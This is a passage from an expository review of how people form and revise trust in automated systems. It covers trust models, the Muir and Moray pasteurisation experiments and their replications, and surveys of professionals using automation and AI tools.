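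Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, shaped by personality, culture and beliefs. *Learned trust* comes from experience with a particular system. *Situational trust* depends on present circumstances, such as the weather or the operator's workload and mood. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), dispositional trust develops over years or decades and learned trust over hours or days, while situational trust can change within seconds.

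The situational layer includes circumstances that affect the machine and others that affect only the person. If tonight's liquid is unusually thick, the controller is less likely to hold the flow, and the operator should lower her estimate. If she has a headache, she may trust the controller less, but its competence hasn't changed.

### From cues to a judgement

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, try to explain how people form an opinion of a system. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model draws on psychologists' work on how we judge other people. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so we infer it from signs such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Similarly, an operator has to infer a machine's competence from *cues*, such as its past outputs, an error message, a test result or the maker's logo.

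Her judgement will be accurate only if the cues meet four conditions. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had trouble with all four:

- **Relevance.** The cue must vary with how well the system works. The officers' chart plots would have agreed with the satellite receiver whether it was right or wrong.
- **Availability.** The person must have access to the cue. The alarm for diverging positions never sounded.
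- **Detection.** The person must notice the cue. The receiver's own warning was too brief to rely on.
- **Utilisation.** The person must interpret the cue correctly and give it enough weight. The second officer did not act on the lookouts' reports.

Small losses at each step can combine into a large one. Suppose that 80 per cent of the pump controller's failures leave a visible sign, the operator notices 70 per cent of the signs, and she interprets 90 per cent of those correctly. She will then register only about half of the failures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50). Even if she noticed every sign, she would register only 72 per cent. This calculation is a simplification, because Schlicker and colleagues give no formula and expect people to combine cues in more complicated ways.

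A judgement of competence can be justified but inaccurate. If a controller's log shows no failures because its recorder was broken, an operator who reads the log carefully will be justified in concluding that the controller is reliable, but she may be wrong. Repairing the recorder would help, but telling her to be more careful would not.

Two people can interpret the same cues correctly and still disagree if their standards differ. In Schlicker and colleagues' example, a novice may be satisfied with a diagnostic system that is right 85 per cent of the time, while an expert who could do better unaided may require 95 per cent. People with the same standard can also face different levels of competence. A system might classify skin cancers with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin but only 80 per cent on dark skin, so it would meet a 90 per cent requirement for a patient with light skin but not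 for one with dark skin.

Many cues come from other people's judgements. A designer tests the system and publishes an accuracy figure, a certifier awards a label, and a colleague says that it works well. These second-hand cues save a lot of effort, but they depend on the standards of whoever provides them. A manager who praises the pump controller may mean that it has cut costs. Some second-hand cues are fraudulent, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

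Laypeople seem to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to results from large-scale testing. Suppose the operator has seen the controller hold the flow on 8 shifts out of 10, and then reads the log of another 100 shifts, on which it succeeded 95 times. If all the shifts were alike, she should combine the two records and expect success about 94 per cent of the time (103 out of 110). She has good reason to stay near 80 per cent only if she thinks her own shifts are harder than those in the log, or that the log is unreliable.

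In Schlicker and colleagues' model, a person's opinion of a system has three parts: the respects in which it seems trustworthy, those in which it doesn't, and those she is unsure about. She trusts the system once the favourable part is large enough, and a high propensity to trust lowers how large it must be. Propensity had a different effect in Biswas and colleagues' results, where it raised people's estimates of accuracy, but it could well have both effects.

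### Trust as a function of past performance

The assessment model does not give a rule for how much an operator should change her mind after a good or bad shift. Lee and Moray produced one of the earliest such rules from their 1992 pasteurisation experiment. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray summarised these changes in a "trust transfer function":

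T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after trial t, and T(t−1) is trust after the trial before.
- P(t) and P(t−1) are the plant's performance on those two trials, measured as output divided by input.
- F(t) and F(t−1) represent the occurrence of a fault on each trial.
- A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. A₂ is negative if faults reduce trust.
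- φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ control how far earlier trust, performance and faults carry over into the present.
- a(t) is random variation.

Suppose a fault immediately lowers an operator's trust by 3 points, φ₁ is 0.6 and φ₃ is zero. If everything else stays the same, her trust will be 1.8 points below normal after the next trial, then about 1.1 and 0.6 points below after the following two. A positive φ₃ would make the recovery slower. This gradual recovery fits the findings in John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), where the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials.

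The formula describes the ratings, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it may apply only to this experiment. The formula also leaves out perceived competence. It uses the experimenters' measurements of performance and faults, so it predicts that an operator will lose trust after a fault she never noticed.

A later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also describe, reintroduces the operator's belief about what the automation can do. Each time she gets new information, her trust moves part of the way towards that belief. Suppose it moves a quarter of the way each time, and her trust and belief both start at 0.60. If her belief rises to 0.80 and stays there, her trust rises to 0.65 and then to about 0.69. This is very close to the cognitive model of trust, except that trust lags behind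 perceived competence.

Itoh and Tanaka rank the automation's operating conditions from easy to difficult and ask in which of them the operator trusts it. Her trust is 1 in conditions where she considers it dependable and 0 where she considers it undependable. Where she cannot predict what it will do, her trust is somewhere in between, depending on her personality and experience. Her trust is therefore a step function, jumping between levels as conditions get harder. Her overall trust is the average across all conditions.

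Suppose the operator judges the controller under ten conditions. She considers it dependable in the six easiest (a score of 1), is undecided about the next two (0.5), and expects it to fail in the two hardest (0). Her overall trust, the average of these scores, is 0.70. But this average gives a rare start-up as much weight as ordinary running. If the six easiest conditions account for 90 shifts in 100, the next two for 5 in total, and the two hardest for the other 5, her average trust over actual shifts is about 0.93.

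Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite research by Madhavan and colleagues in which operators lost more trust when automation failed on easy tasks than on difficult ones. The step function may explain this difference. If the controller cannot hold a steady flow of water, the operator has reason to doubt it in every harder condition. A failed start-up gives her much less reason to doubt it during steady running.

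### A Bayesian example

Another way to model revision is to treat the operator's estimate as a running tally of successes and failures. Suppose her first impression of the controller is worth four successes and one failure. Its perceived competence is then 4/(4+1) = 0.80. Over the next ten shifts, the controller holds the flow nine times and fails once. She adds these results to the tally, which gives 13 successes out of 15, or 0.87.

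This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, if the controller has the same chance of success on each shift. Statisticians represent the starting tally with a *Beta distribution*, whose two parameters here are 4 and 1. A larger tally means she is more sure.

Now suppose she counts each failure three times. Her tally becomes 13 successes and 4 failures, and her estimate falls to 13/17 = 0.76. The same ten shifts have made her think less of the controller, although it did better on them than she had expected.

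| Starting impression | Start | After one failure | After nine successes and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 shifts | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Worth 50 shifts | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Worth 5 shifts, failures count three times | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

A single failure changes an operator's judgement of a system's competence much less when that judgement rests on 50 shifts of experience than when it is a guess, so early judgements should be the least stable. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives and found that it increased, but an increase alone does not show that early judgements are less stable than later ones.

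Guo and Yang built a model of trust on the same tally. It adds one weight to the success count after each success and a separate weight to the failure count after each failure, and it fits both weights to each person. (The formula in Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' review reverses the cases for failures.) In a test on data from an earlier experiment, the model predicted people's trust better than Lee and Moray's function. But it calculates trust directly from the tally, so it cannot distinguish an operator who judges the controller less competent from one whose judgement is unchanged but who feels less comfortable.

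The tally also ignores the order of events, so three failures in a row have the same effect as three spread over a month. People do not seem to judge systems this way. Itoh, Abe and Tanaka (1999), in *Trust in and use of automation*, compared continuous malfunctions with separate ones in two experiments and found that trust depended on the pattern. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, studied the effects of both these patterns and reliability.

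Operators are often right to consider the pattern of failures as well as the number. Three failures in a row suggest that something has broken and will stay broken until someone repairs it, while scattered failures suggest bad luck or difficult shifts. An operator who knows that a technician has just replaced the faulty sensor should also discount the failures it caused, although a simple tally of the controller's failures would always include them.

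### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Researchers often say that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tested this with 75 people, who had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, they chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

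| First choice | Final choice | Change in trust when the aid was right | Change in trust when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.9 | Too few cases |
| Right | Wrong | Too few cases | −5.0 |

Failures changed trust more than successes did. In the two rows that allow a direct comparison, a failure lowered trust by between two and a half and just over three times as much as a success raised it.

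This does not show that people give failures too much weight, because someone who expects a machine to work should be more surprised by a failure than by a success, and so should change her mind more. In the pump example, with every shift counting once, a first success raises the operator's estimate from 0.80 to 0.83, but a first failure lowers it to 0.67. The failure changes her estimate four times as much as the success does, even though she has no bias against the machine.

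The same arithmetic accounts for most of the difference in the picture experiment. By the end, average trust in the three groups was about 57, 74 and 82, or 71 overall. If these ratings were estimates of the aid's accuracy, an unbiased person at 71 would lower her rating about 2.4 times as much after a failure as she would raise it after a success. The observed ratios of about 2.6 and 3.1 are only slightly higher. This comparison is rough, because trust ratings are not estimates of accuracy and averages hide differences between people. But it suggests that "negativity bias", a common name for the effect, may be misleading.

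The results of *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also fit this explanation. People who had only read about a construction robot gave it an average trust score of 65.3. The score rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials and displayed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. An unbiased person who gave their first impression as much weight as about two trials would go from 65.3 to 76.5 and then to 57.8.

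After the robot apologised with a sad face, trust recovered to 65.6, although the robot had not completed another task. A tally of successes and failures does not easily explain this recovery. People may have taken the apology as evidence that the robot could recognise its own mistakes, which is a kind of competence. Or the apology may have improved their feelings towards the robot without changing their estimate of what it could do. We cannot tell which from the trust scores alone.

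A robot's first failure seems to reduce trust more than later ones do. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern. A tally predicts it too, since two failures in a row would take the operator from 0.80 to 0.67 and then to 0.57, a smaller drop the second time. The same paper suggests that people adapt more easily to a failure that recurs in the same form. It mentions professional dancers who came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its patterns.

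Trust can grow in the long run even if each failure lowers it more than each success raises it, because a good machine succeeds much more often than it fails. If each success adds 1.5 points and each failure subtracts 4.5, an aid that is right nine times in ten will gain 9 points over ten trials. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, similarly found in a computer simulation that total losses of trust stayed below total gains, even though a single failure had a larger effect than a single success. The simulation shows what its assumptions imply, but it is not evidence about people.

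The picture experiment also suggests that people judge an aid partly by how things turn out. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up with the wrong answer, but 3.7 if they kept the right one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* attributes this to *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. But participants decided whether to follow the aid, and they probably followed it more when they trusted it more. If so, they had more trust to lose in the cases where they switched to the wrong answer, which could explain part of the difference.

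### Whether people revise their estimates enough

Biswas and colleagues compared people's revisions with those prescribed by Bayes' rule. The assistant was right on 30 per cent of the grammar questions, 60 per cent of the travel questions and 90 per cent of the picture questions. Participants did ten trials of each type, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right on the next trial.

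To apply Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how sure each person was at the start, so they asked what participants would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. For example, if someone starts at 80 per cent and says she would go up to 83 or down to 67, her initial impression carries as much weight as about five trials. On average, participants' actual revisions were about half as large as Bayes' rule required, so after one incorrect answer this person would go down to about 73 per cent instead of 67.

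This result suggests that people are slow to learn how good a system is, but it may overstate the problem. The benchmark depends on people's guesses about their own reactions, so they may have revised sensibly but overestimated beforehand how much one answer would change their judgement. Random errors in those guesses would also make the revisions look too small. The strictest analysis excluded more than half of the trials, mainly because some people's guesses did not make sense, although including more trials gave similar results. The main figure combines correct and incorrect answers, so it does not show whether people gave failures extra weight.

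### Who adjusts most

In the picture experiment, each extra point of propensity to trust, on a 100-point scale, still went with 0.45 of a point more trust after all 40 trials. Propensity did not significantly change how much people adjusted their trust after each trial.

That is more than would remain if propensity only set a weak starting estimate. If that estimate counted as much as five trials, just 11 per cent of propensity's effect would remain after 40 more trials. For 45 per cent to remain, the estimate would have to count as much as about 33 trials. Perhaps some people choose high numbers on every scale. Or propensity may keep affecting trust directly, as in a model by Akash and colleagues that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe. In that model, a person's trust depends on recent experience, past levels of trust and a fixed expectation that experience never changes.

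*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) found that people who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in its reliability, whether it got better or worse. In the experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied.

The difference disappeared when the researchers influenced what people blamed for the aid's errors. They conclude that blaming causes outside the automation helps people learn where it works well and where it doesn't. An operator who blames a dirty sensor for a bad shift has learned when to be careful, while one who decides the controller is useless has learned very little and may not notice when it improves.

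People may also respond differently to a machine and a person who perform equally well. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this in *The dynamics of trust* (2000) with two experiments on simulated process control. Lee and See explain that some participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases.

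The relationship between trust and handing over control had the same form for both partners but was weaker for the supposed human. With the supposed human, participants were also more likely to hand over the pump if they thought they themselves would not seem very trustworthy. This did not matter with the automatic controller. The result concerns how people act on trust more than how they revise their estimates, but it is a reason for caution in applying models of trust between people to machines.

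### Errors nobody notices

Nearly all these models assume that the person finds out whether the machine succeeded. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every trial. In the picture experiment, people learned whether their final choice was right, and because there were only two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been right too. Guo and Yang's model assumes that each result is clearly good or bad and that the person immediately knows which.

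At work, people often don't find out that an automated system has failed. Suppose the controller succeeds on 80 shifts out of 100, and the operator notices only half of its 20 failures. She counts the other ten as successes. If she started from a tally of four successes and one failure, she now has 94 successes out of 105, or about 0.90. If she keeps missing half the failures, more experience will make her more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

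People underrate a machine when they don't notice its successes. A controller may correct hundreds of small dips in the flow that nobody sees, then fail to correct one that everybody remembers. An alarm's false warnings are obvious, but a fault it fails to detect may never be discovered. Whether people overrate or underrate a machine therefore depends partly on which of its results they can see.

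Operators also learn less about machines they have stopped using. Suppose an operator will leave the pumps to the controller only while her estimate of its reliability is above 0.70, and the controller fails on her first shift. Her estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.67, so she switches to manual control. Even if the controller would have held the flow on 95 of the next 100 shifts, she won't find out unless she tries it again or hears from someone who has.

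## How well perceived competence predicts trust in experiments

According to the cognitive model, an operator who comes to think better of a controller will trust it more. To test this, some researchers ask people to rate both a machine's competence and their trust in it, then measure how closely the two ratings correlate. Others make the machine better or worse and see whether trust rises or falls with it. Muir and Moray did both in *Trust in automation. Part II*, still one of the most cited studies on the subject.

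### Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The participants ran a simulated milk plant, which Jieun Lee describes in detail. A pump sent raw milk from a main vat through a heater. Participants adjusted the heater's steam by hand, but could either type in the pump's speed or leave it to an automatic controller. They tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat.

Muir and Moray recruited graduate students who knew engineering or process control. According to Lee's comparison of the studies, there were only six, all men. The students trained until they scored at least 80 per cent, and could earn a bonus. They then ran versions of the plant that differed only in the pump. The pump's response to commands and its display could each be exact, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a varying amount, which made nine combinations.

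In Lee's version of the plant, the constant error was 10 per cent. Suppose a participant asks for 20 litres a second. If the pump has a constant control error, it delivers 22 litres, and an accurate display reads 22. If only the display has the error, it also reads 22, but the pump delivers the correct 20 litres, so the milk is unaffected.

After each run, participants rated the pump by marking a point on a line from "not at all" to "extremely high". This table summarizes the main questions as Lee adapted them.

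| Rating | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| Competence | How properly the pump works, and how well it delivers the flow they asked for |
| Responsibility | How well it does the task it was designed for and keeps up the volume in the system |
| Predictability | How far they can predict its behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far they can count on it to do its job |
| Faith | How well it will cope with other situations in future |
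| Overall trust | How far they trust the pump |

Muir and Moray then used regression, which measures how much of the variation in one rating goes with variation in others. Muir had suggested that people's expectations might multiply, so that an operator's belief in a machine's competence would count for more if the operator also thought it responsible. But Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the equations Muir and Moray applied to their data added the ratings together.

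Overall trust depended mainly on perceived competence. According to Lee, competence predicted trust better than responsibility did in every version of the plant except the one with a constant control error and a changing display error.

Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Trust was highest when the pump was exact, lower when it had a constant error, and lowest when the error kept changing. An operator can correct for a constant error. If the pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, she can ask for 18.2 litres to get 20. According to Israelsen, Muir observed that operators could learn to trust an unreliable system as long as it was consistent.

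Trust did not fall in proportion to the size of the fault. Balfe and colleagues, summarising this line of research, say that small errors can greatly reduce trust, while operators become less and less sensitive as errors grow. This makes sense if operators treat an error as evidence that the machine is defective, since a pump that is 10 per cent out is only slightly stronger evidence of a defect than one that is 5 per cent out.

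Distrust in one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent component of the plant or to other systems. Participants seem to have judged which component was at fault and lowered their trust in that component alone.

### Two replications

Lee repeated the experiment in Japan with twelve male students, and again with twelve engineering students, half of them women. The second replication partly draws on work by Long and colleagues. Three people in the first group and two in the second lost control of the vat's volume and crashed the plant, so Lee left out their data.

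| | Original | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Average performance score | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Errors that significantly lowered overall trust | Control and display | Display | Display |
| Better predictor of trust | Competence | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Best early predictor | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |

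In both replications, a display with a changing error lowered average trust by 8 or 9 points out of 100, from about 83 to 75, but did not significantly lower the performance score. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that people lose trust in a machine that shows signs of incompetence even if output does not suffer.

A constant control error had nearly the opposite effect. In the second replication it reduced the score from about 90 to 84, a significant drop. Trust fell by about 6 points, but with only ten people this could be chance. Perhaps participants based their trust in the pump on the faults they could see rather than the milk they lost. The cognitive model predicts this, because a loss of competence that nobody perceives should not affect trust. But the evidence is weak, because the two kinds of error affected trust by similar amounts.

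Distrust also spread from the pump's display to its control, as it had in the original experiment. When the display's error kept changing, participants in the second replication rated their trust in the control at 69, compared with 81 when the display was accurate. They had some reason to doubt both, since an operator who sees a wrong number may not know which one caused it. In interviews after the first replication, nine of the twelve students said they knew that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell control errors from display errors.

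### Whether trust begins with faith

In Muir and Moray's experiments, trust depended first on faith and only later on predictability, the reverse of what Muir had expected. In Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at each of four points, from participants' first use of the automatic pump to the experiment itself. It accounted for 86 to 92 per cent of the variation in trust, while faith accounted for 26 to 69 per cent.

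The second replication gave much the same result, except at the end of training, when faith accounted for 72 per cent of the variation and dependability for only 24. Lee noticed that participants by then felt they understood how the plant worked, and suggested that this feeling may produce faith.

FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. The atlas lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as "failed". The failure concerns the order in which the bases of trust appear, not the link between competence and trust, which Lee and colleagues tested separately.

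Lee thinks the order may have changed because automation is now everywhere, whereas Muir's participants in the 1980s were less used to it. That is possible, but the studies also differed in country, language, bonus and probably the pump's default speed. The original finding was also fragile. If each of Muir and Moray's regressions used one rating from each of six people, a correlation would have needed to exceed 0.81 to be significant. With so few people, one or two participants could easily change which of three similar ratings came first.

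Dependability may have predicted trust so well because of how the questions were worded. Asking how far you can count on the pump to do its job is almost the same as asking how far you trust it. Faith requires a guess about the future, and a pump that is consistently bad could still be rated as predictable. Lee's participants answered in Japanese, so the questions may have been closer or further apart in meaning than they look in English. Still, the safest conclusion is that neither the original order nor the new one is strong evidence of how trust develops.

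### Competence or responsibility

Lee's other disagreement with Muir and Moray looks more damaging to the cognitive model. In the first replication, ratings of responsibility explained 76 per cent of the variation in trust, and ratings of competence explained 62 per cent. Responsibility also explained more of the variation in the second replication, but the figures for that study need care. For one version of the plant, the thesis gives the variation explained by competence as −0.54, which a regression of this kind cannot produce.

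The ratings of competence and responsibility were strongly correlated (0.79). From these figures, the two together would account for about 79 per cent of the variation in trust. Competence adds about 3 percentage points to what responsibility explains alone, and responsibility adds about 17 to what competence explains alone. The other 59 points could be attributed to either rating. Muir and Moray had found the same overlap and concluded that both ratings mattered.

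In Muir's theory, responsibility refers to the motives of the people behind a machine, but participants answering the responsibility question rated only how well the pump did its job. So the competence and responsibility questions were both about competence, the first at delivering the requested flow and the second at keeping the plant supplied.

Lee's interviews suggest why the second task may have mattered more. After trying the automatic pump, seven of eleven students said a high score was most important to their trust, and for all seven, trust correlated most closely with responsibility. Among the four who cared more about understanding the plant, trust correlated most closely with responsibility for two and with competence for the other two.

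How people used the pump may also have affected what best predicted their trust. In the first replication, competence was a better predictor than responsibility for the three participants who always ran the pump by hand, while the reverse was true for the three who always left it on automatic. Lee suggests that people who leave a pump on automatic care more about how it serves the whole plant than about whether it follows each command. With three people in each group, this is only a plausible guess.

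Lee's results suggest that trust follows competence at whatever task the operator cares about. This fits the model, and doesn't show that trust depends on something other than competence. The experiment didn't test the role of responsibility in Muir's original sense, because none of the questions were about the pump's makers.

### The railway signallers

Balfe and colleagues wanted to know whether findings from simulated plants would hold for professionals using real automation. They observed 21 men at four British rail signalling centres, all with at least five years' experience of working with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). A researcher sat beside each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded his activity every five seconds. The signaller then rated his agreement with 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS".

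Balfe and colleagues compared eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot, all at the same workstation. Those who intervened little agreed more strongly that they trusted the system, and gave higher ratings for understanding how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three statements about competence. The researchers conclude that understanding was the strongest dimension, and that trust in real safety-critical systems may work differently from trust in a laboratory.

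However, they tested which ratings separated signallers who intervened a lot from those who intervened little, not which ratings best predicted trust. A signaller might trust the system completely and still set a route himself because he knows about a delay that isn't in the timetable.

The sample was also very small for this purpose. With groups of eight and five, average ratings of competence had to differ by about one and a quarter standard deviations to be significant. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity also takes 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so some of the differences are probably real, but the data can't establish that understanding matters more than reliability, on which the groups also differed.

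Another problem is that the signallers may have agreed about the system's competence. Balfe and colleagues point out that safety-critical automation has to be highly reliable. Suppose every operator at a plant thinks the controller succeeds on 95 shifts in 100. Some will still trust it more than others, and perceived competence cannot explain the difference. But all of them would trust it less if they thought it succeeded on only 50. So perceived competence can be essential to trust even when it explains none of the differences in trust among people who use the same good system.

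Understanding may also have had its effect through perceived competence. A signaller who knows the system's rules can tell whether it was right to hold back a train, while one who doesn't may see only that the train has stopped. The first signaller would intervene less because he has better evidence that the system is doing its job.

### The bank employees

A recent survey, *Trust in AI Revisited* (Karg, Jäger and Asprion, 2026), seems to contradict the model more directly. In it, 97 employees of a large Swiss bank rated ChatGPT's performance, process and purpose, their own propensity to trust technology, and their trust in AI. Performance included reliability and predictability, and largely overlapped with perceived competence.

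Performance did not significantly predict trust. Its standardised coefficient was 0.22, meaning that people who rated performance one standard deviation higher had trust about 0.22 standard deviations higher if their other ratings were the same. Purpose (0.30) and propensity to trust (0.34) were both significant predictors. In an earlier survey that asked 105 students the same questions, performance was the strongest predictor, at 0.38.

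This is weak evidence that performance doesn't matter to bank employees. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the performance coefficient runs from −0.03 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero or well above the students' figure. The two surveys are compatible with a single value of around 0.3. Karg and colleagues also warn that their overall model may not fit the data.

The coefficient is low partly because it leaves out the variation that performance ratings share with the other ratings. People with a high propensity to trust rated ChatGPT's performance much higher, with a coefficient of 0.56. Employees who thought ChatGPT performed well also tended to trust it more, with a simple correlation of a little over 0.5, calculated from the published figures. After controlling for their propensity to trust and their opinion of ChatGPT's purpose, it is no longer clear that performance ratings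 help predict trust.

Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees were at an early stage, when disposition and purpose matter most. The bank did not use ChatGPT for work, so its staff had probably become familiar with it at home. This explanation is reasonable, but students may not have had more experience than the employees, and the survey did not follow anyone over time. The questions were also not about a particular task or risk. An employee who would trust ChatGPT to draft a birthday message but not to check a loan agreement would have had to give a single answer covering both.

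In other surveys, expected performance predicts trust modestly, alongside other influences. In *Supporting creative agency* (2026), a survey on generative AI in art education, the expectation that AI would perform well predicted trust with a coefficient of 0.20. Social influence, roughly what other people think one should do, had a coefficient of 0.26. The coefficients for ease of use and practical support were close to 0.20.

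### Why ratings of competence and trust go together

In all these surveys and regressions, the same people rated the machine and their trust in it at about the same time. So the ratings could agree closely even if judging the machine competent did not cause people to trust it.

The questions may mean nearly the same thing to the people answering them. Some people may also mark everything high and others everything low. If such habits accounted for half of the variation in each rating, they would create a correlation of 0.5 between two otherwise unrelated opinions. To produce the whole link between competence and trust in Lee's first replication, they would have to account for nearly four-fifths of the variation, which seems too much. But habit and similar wording together might explain much of the link.

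A general impression could also influence both answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. An operator who likes a pump, perhaps because it is quiet, may rate it as competent and trustworthy without having judged its competence. A halo effect would reverse part of the cognitive model, because trust, or something close to it, would shape the judgement of competence.

These explanations are hard to exclude using Lee's data. In the first replication, differences between the nine versions of the pump account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. Nearly all the rest comes from people giving different ratings to the same version. We would expect this under the cognitive model, since people can judge the same pump differently, but we would also expect it if some people simply preferred the high end of the scale.

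Trust was much more weakly correlated with what the plant produced. The correlation with the performance score was 0.18 in the first replication and 0.36 in the second, so the score accounted for about 3 and 13 per cent of the variation in trust. Part of this gap supports the model, in which trust depends on the operator's judgement rather than on the facts. But the score also depended on how well participants ran the heater, so it did not measure the pump alone.

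*The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing* (2026) reports that its questions about perceived quality and trust passed two statistical tests of whether they measure different things. The tests check, roughly, whether answers about quality agree more with one another than with answers about trust. Passing them makes it less likely that the two sets of questions are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that one opinion causes the other.

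Perceived competence and trust can also change by different amounts. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023), people rated an industrial robot before and after it failed. Perceived reliability fell from about 94 to 66, and trust from 85 to 64. Trust fell less, so participants did not treat the questions as identical.

### Changing what the machine can do

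Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by varying a machine's performance themselves. If they randomly assign people to a good or a bad version, answering habits should be similar in both groups, so a difference in average trust must come from the difference between the versions.

Perceived competence can have a very large effect on trust. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants trusted applications described as performing well more than those described as performing badly, by 1.6 standard deviations for a self-driving car and 1.9 for both a virtual assistant and a medical diagnosis app. At 1.9, the average person told of good performance would have more trust than about 97 per cent of those told of bad performance. But participants had only a short description to go on, and performance was the part that changed, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much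 performance matters in ordinary use.

In the picture-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people used an aid and saw its mistakes. Each extra percentage point of the aid's reliability raised their final trust by 1.3 points out of 100 and their score on Muir and Moray's trust scale by 1.0 point. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in trust that people's propensity to trust did not explain. This share is substantial, but much smaller than the share that ratings of competence accounted for in Lee's first replication.

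Performance can also outweigh what people believed beforehand. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes a driving experiment that varied an automated car's errors and the information participants received about its risk. This information changed their trust at first, but after they had experienced the car, its errors had a large effect and the information had no significant direct effect. The drives were short, which may have made the latest experience unusually important.

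Professionals can react to errors before anyone points them out. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants rated their trust in an AI system's recommendations before learning whether they were correct. They trusted incorrect recommendations about 0.4 standard deviations less than correct ones. They must have noticed errors in at least some of the advice, so their own judgement of it probably affected their trust.

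Not every experiment finds that reliability affects trust. Israelsen describes research by Wickens and colleagues in which pilots flew with semi-reliable data. Reliability affected the outcome of the experiment but did not measurably affect the trust pilots reported. Perhaps they did not notice the change or had expected the data to be imperfect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of 10 studies that reported correlations and 11 that reported experiments. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26. In the experiments, the average difference in trust between conditions was 0.71 standard deviations, so a typical person in the more favourable condition would have more trust than about 76 per cent of people in the other.

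Those averages cover every factor studied, including the environment and the users, so they don't estimate the effect of performance alone. But Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's performance and other attributes contributed most to trust. The environment had a moderate effect, and they found little evidence that users' characteristics mattered. That last result fits poorly with later findings on propensity to trust, and may reflect how few studies were available in 2011.

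Even a well-run experiment of this kind shows only that a change in performance alters trust, not that it does so by changing people's judgement of competence, as the cognitive model holds. The change might instead make people uneasy directly. To test this, researchers could hold the pump's performance constant and give operators different information about why it failed. One group might learn that a technician has replaced the faulty sensor, and the other that the fault remains. If operators in the first group predict more successes over the next ten shifts and also trust the pump more, their judgement of its competence is the most likely reason.

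## From trust to reliance

In Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Whether an operator relies on a controller also depends on how well she thinks she would manage alone, how serious a mistake would be, how busy she is and how much trouble it is to switch between manual and automatic control. An operator who learns that a technician has repaired her controller may trust it more and still run the pumps by hand, because she thinks she runs them better. A busier colleague may have little faith in the controller but leave it on all day.

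### Trust and self-confidence

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that John Lee ran on the simulated pasteurisation plant for his 1992 thesis. He and Neville Moray published the findings on self-confidence in 1994. Operators rated their trust in the plant's three automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling it manually, and Lee compared these ratings with what the operators chose to automate.

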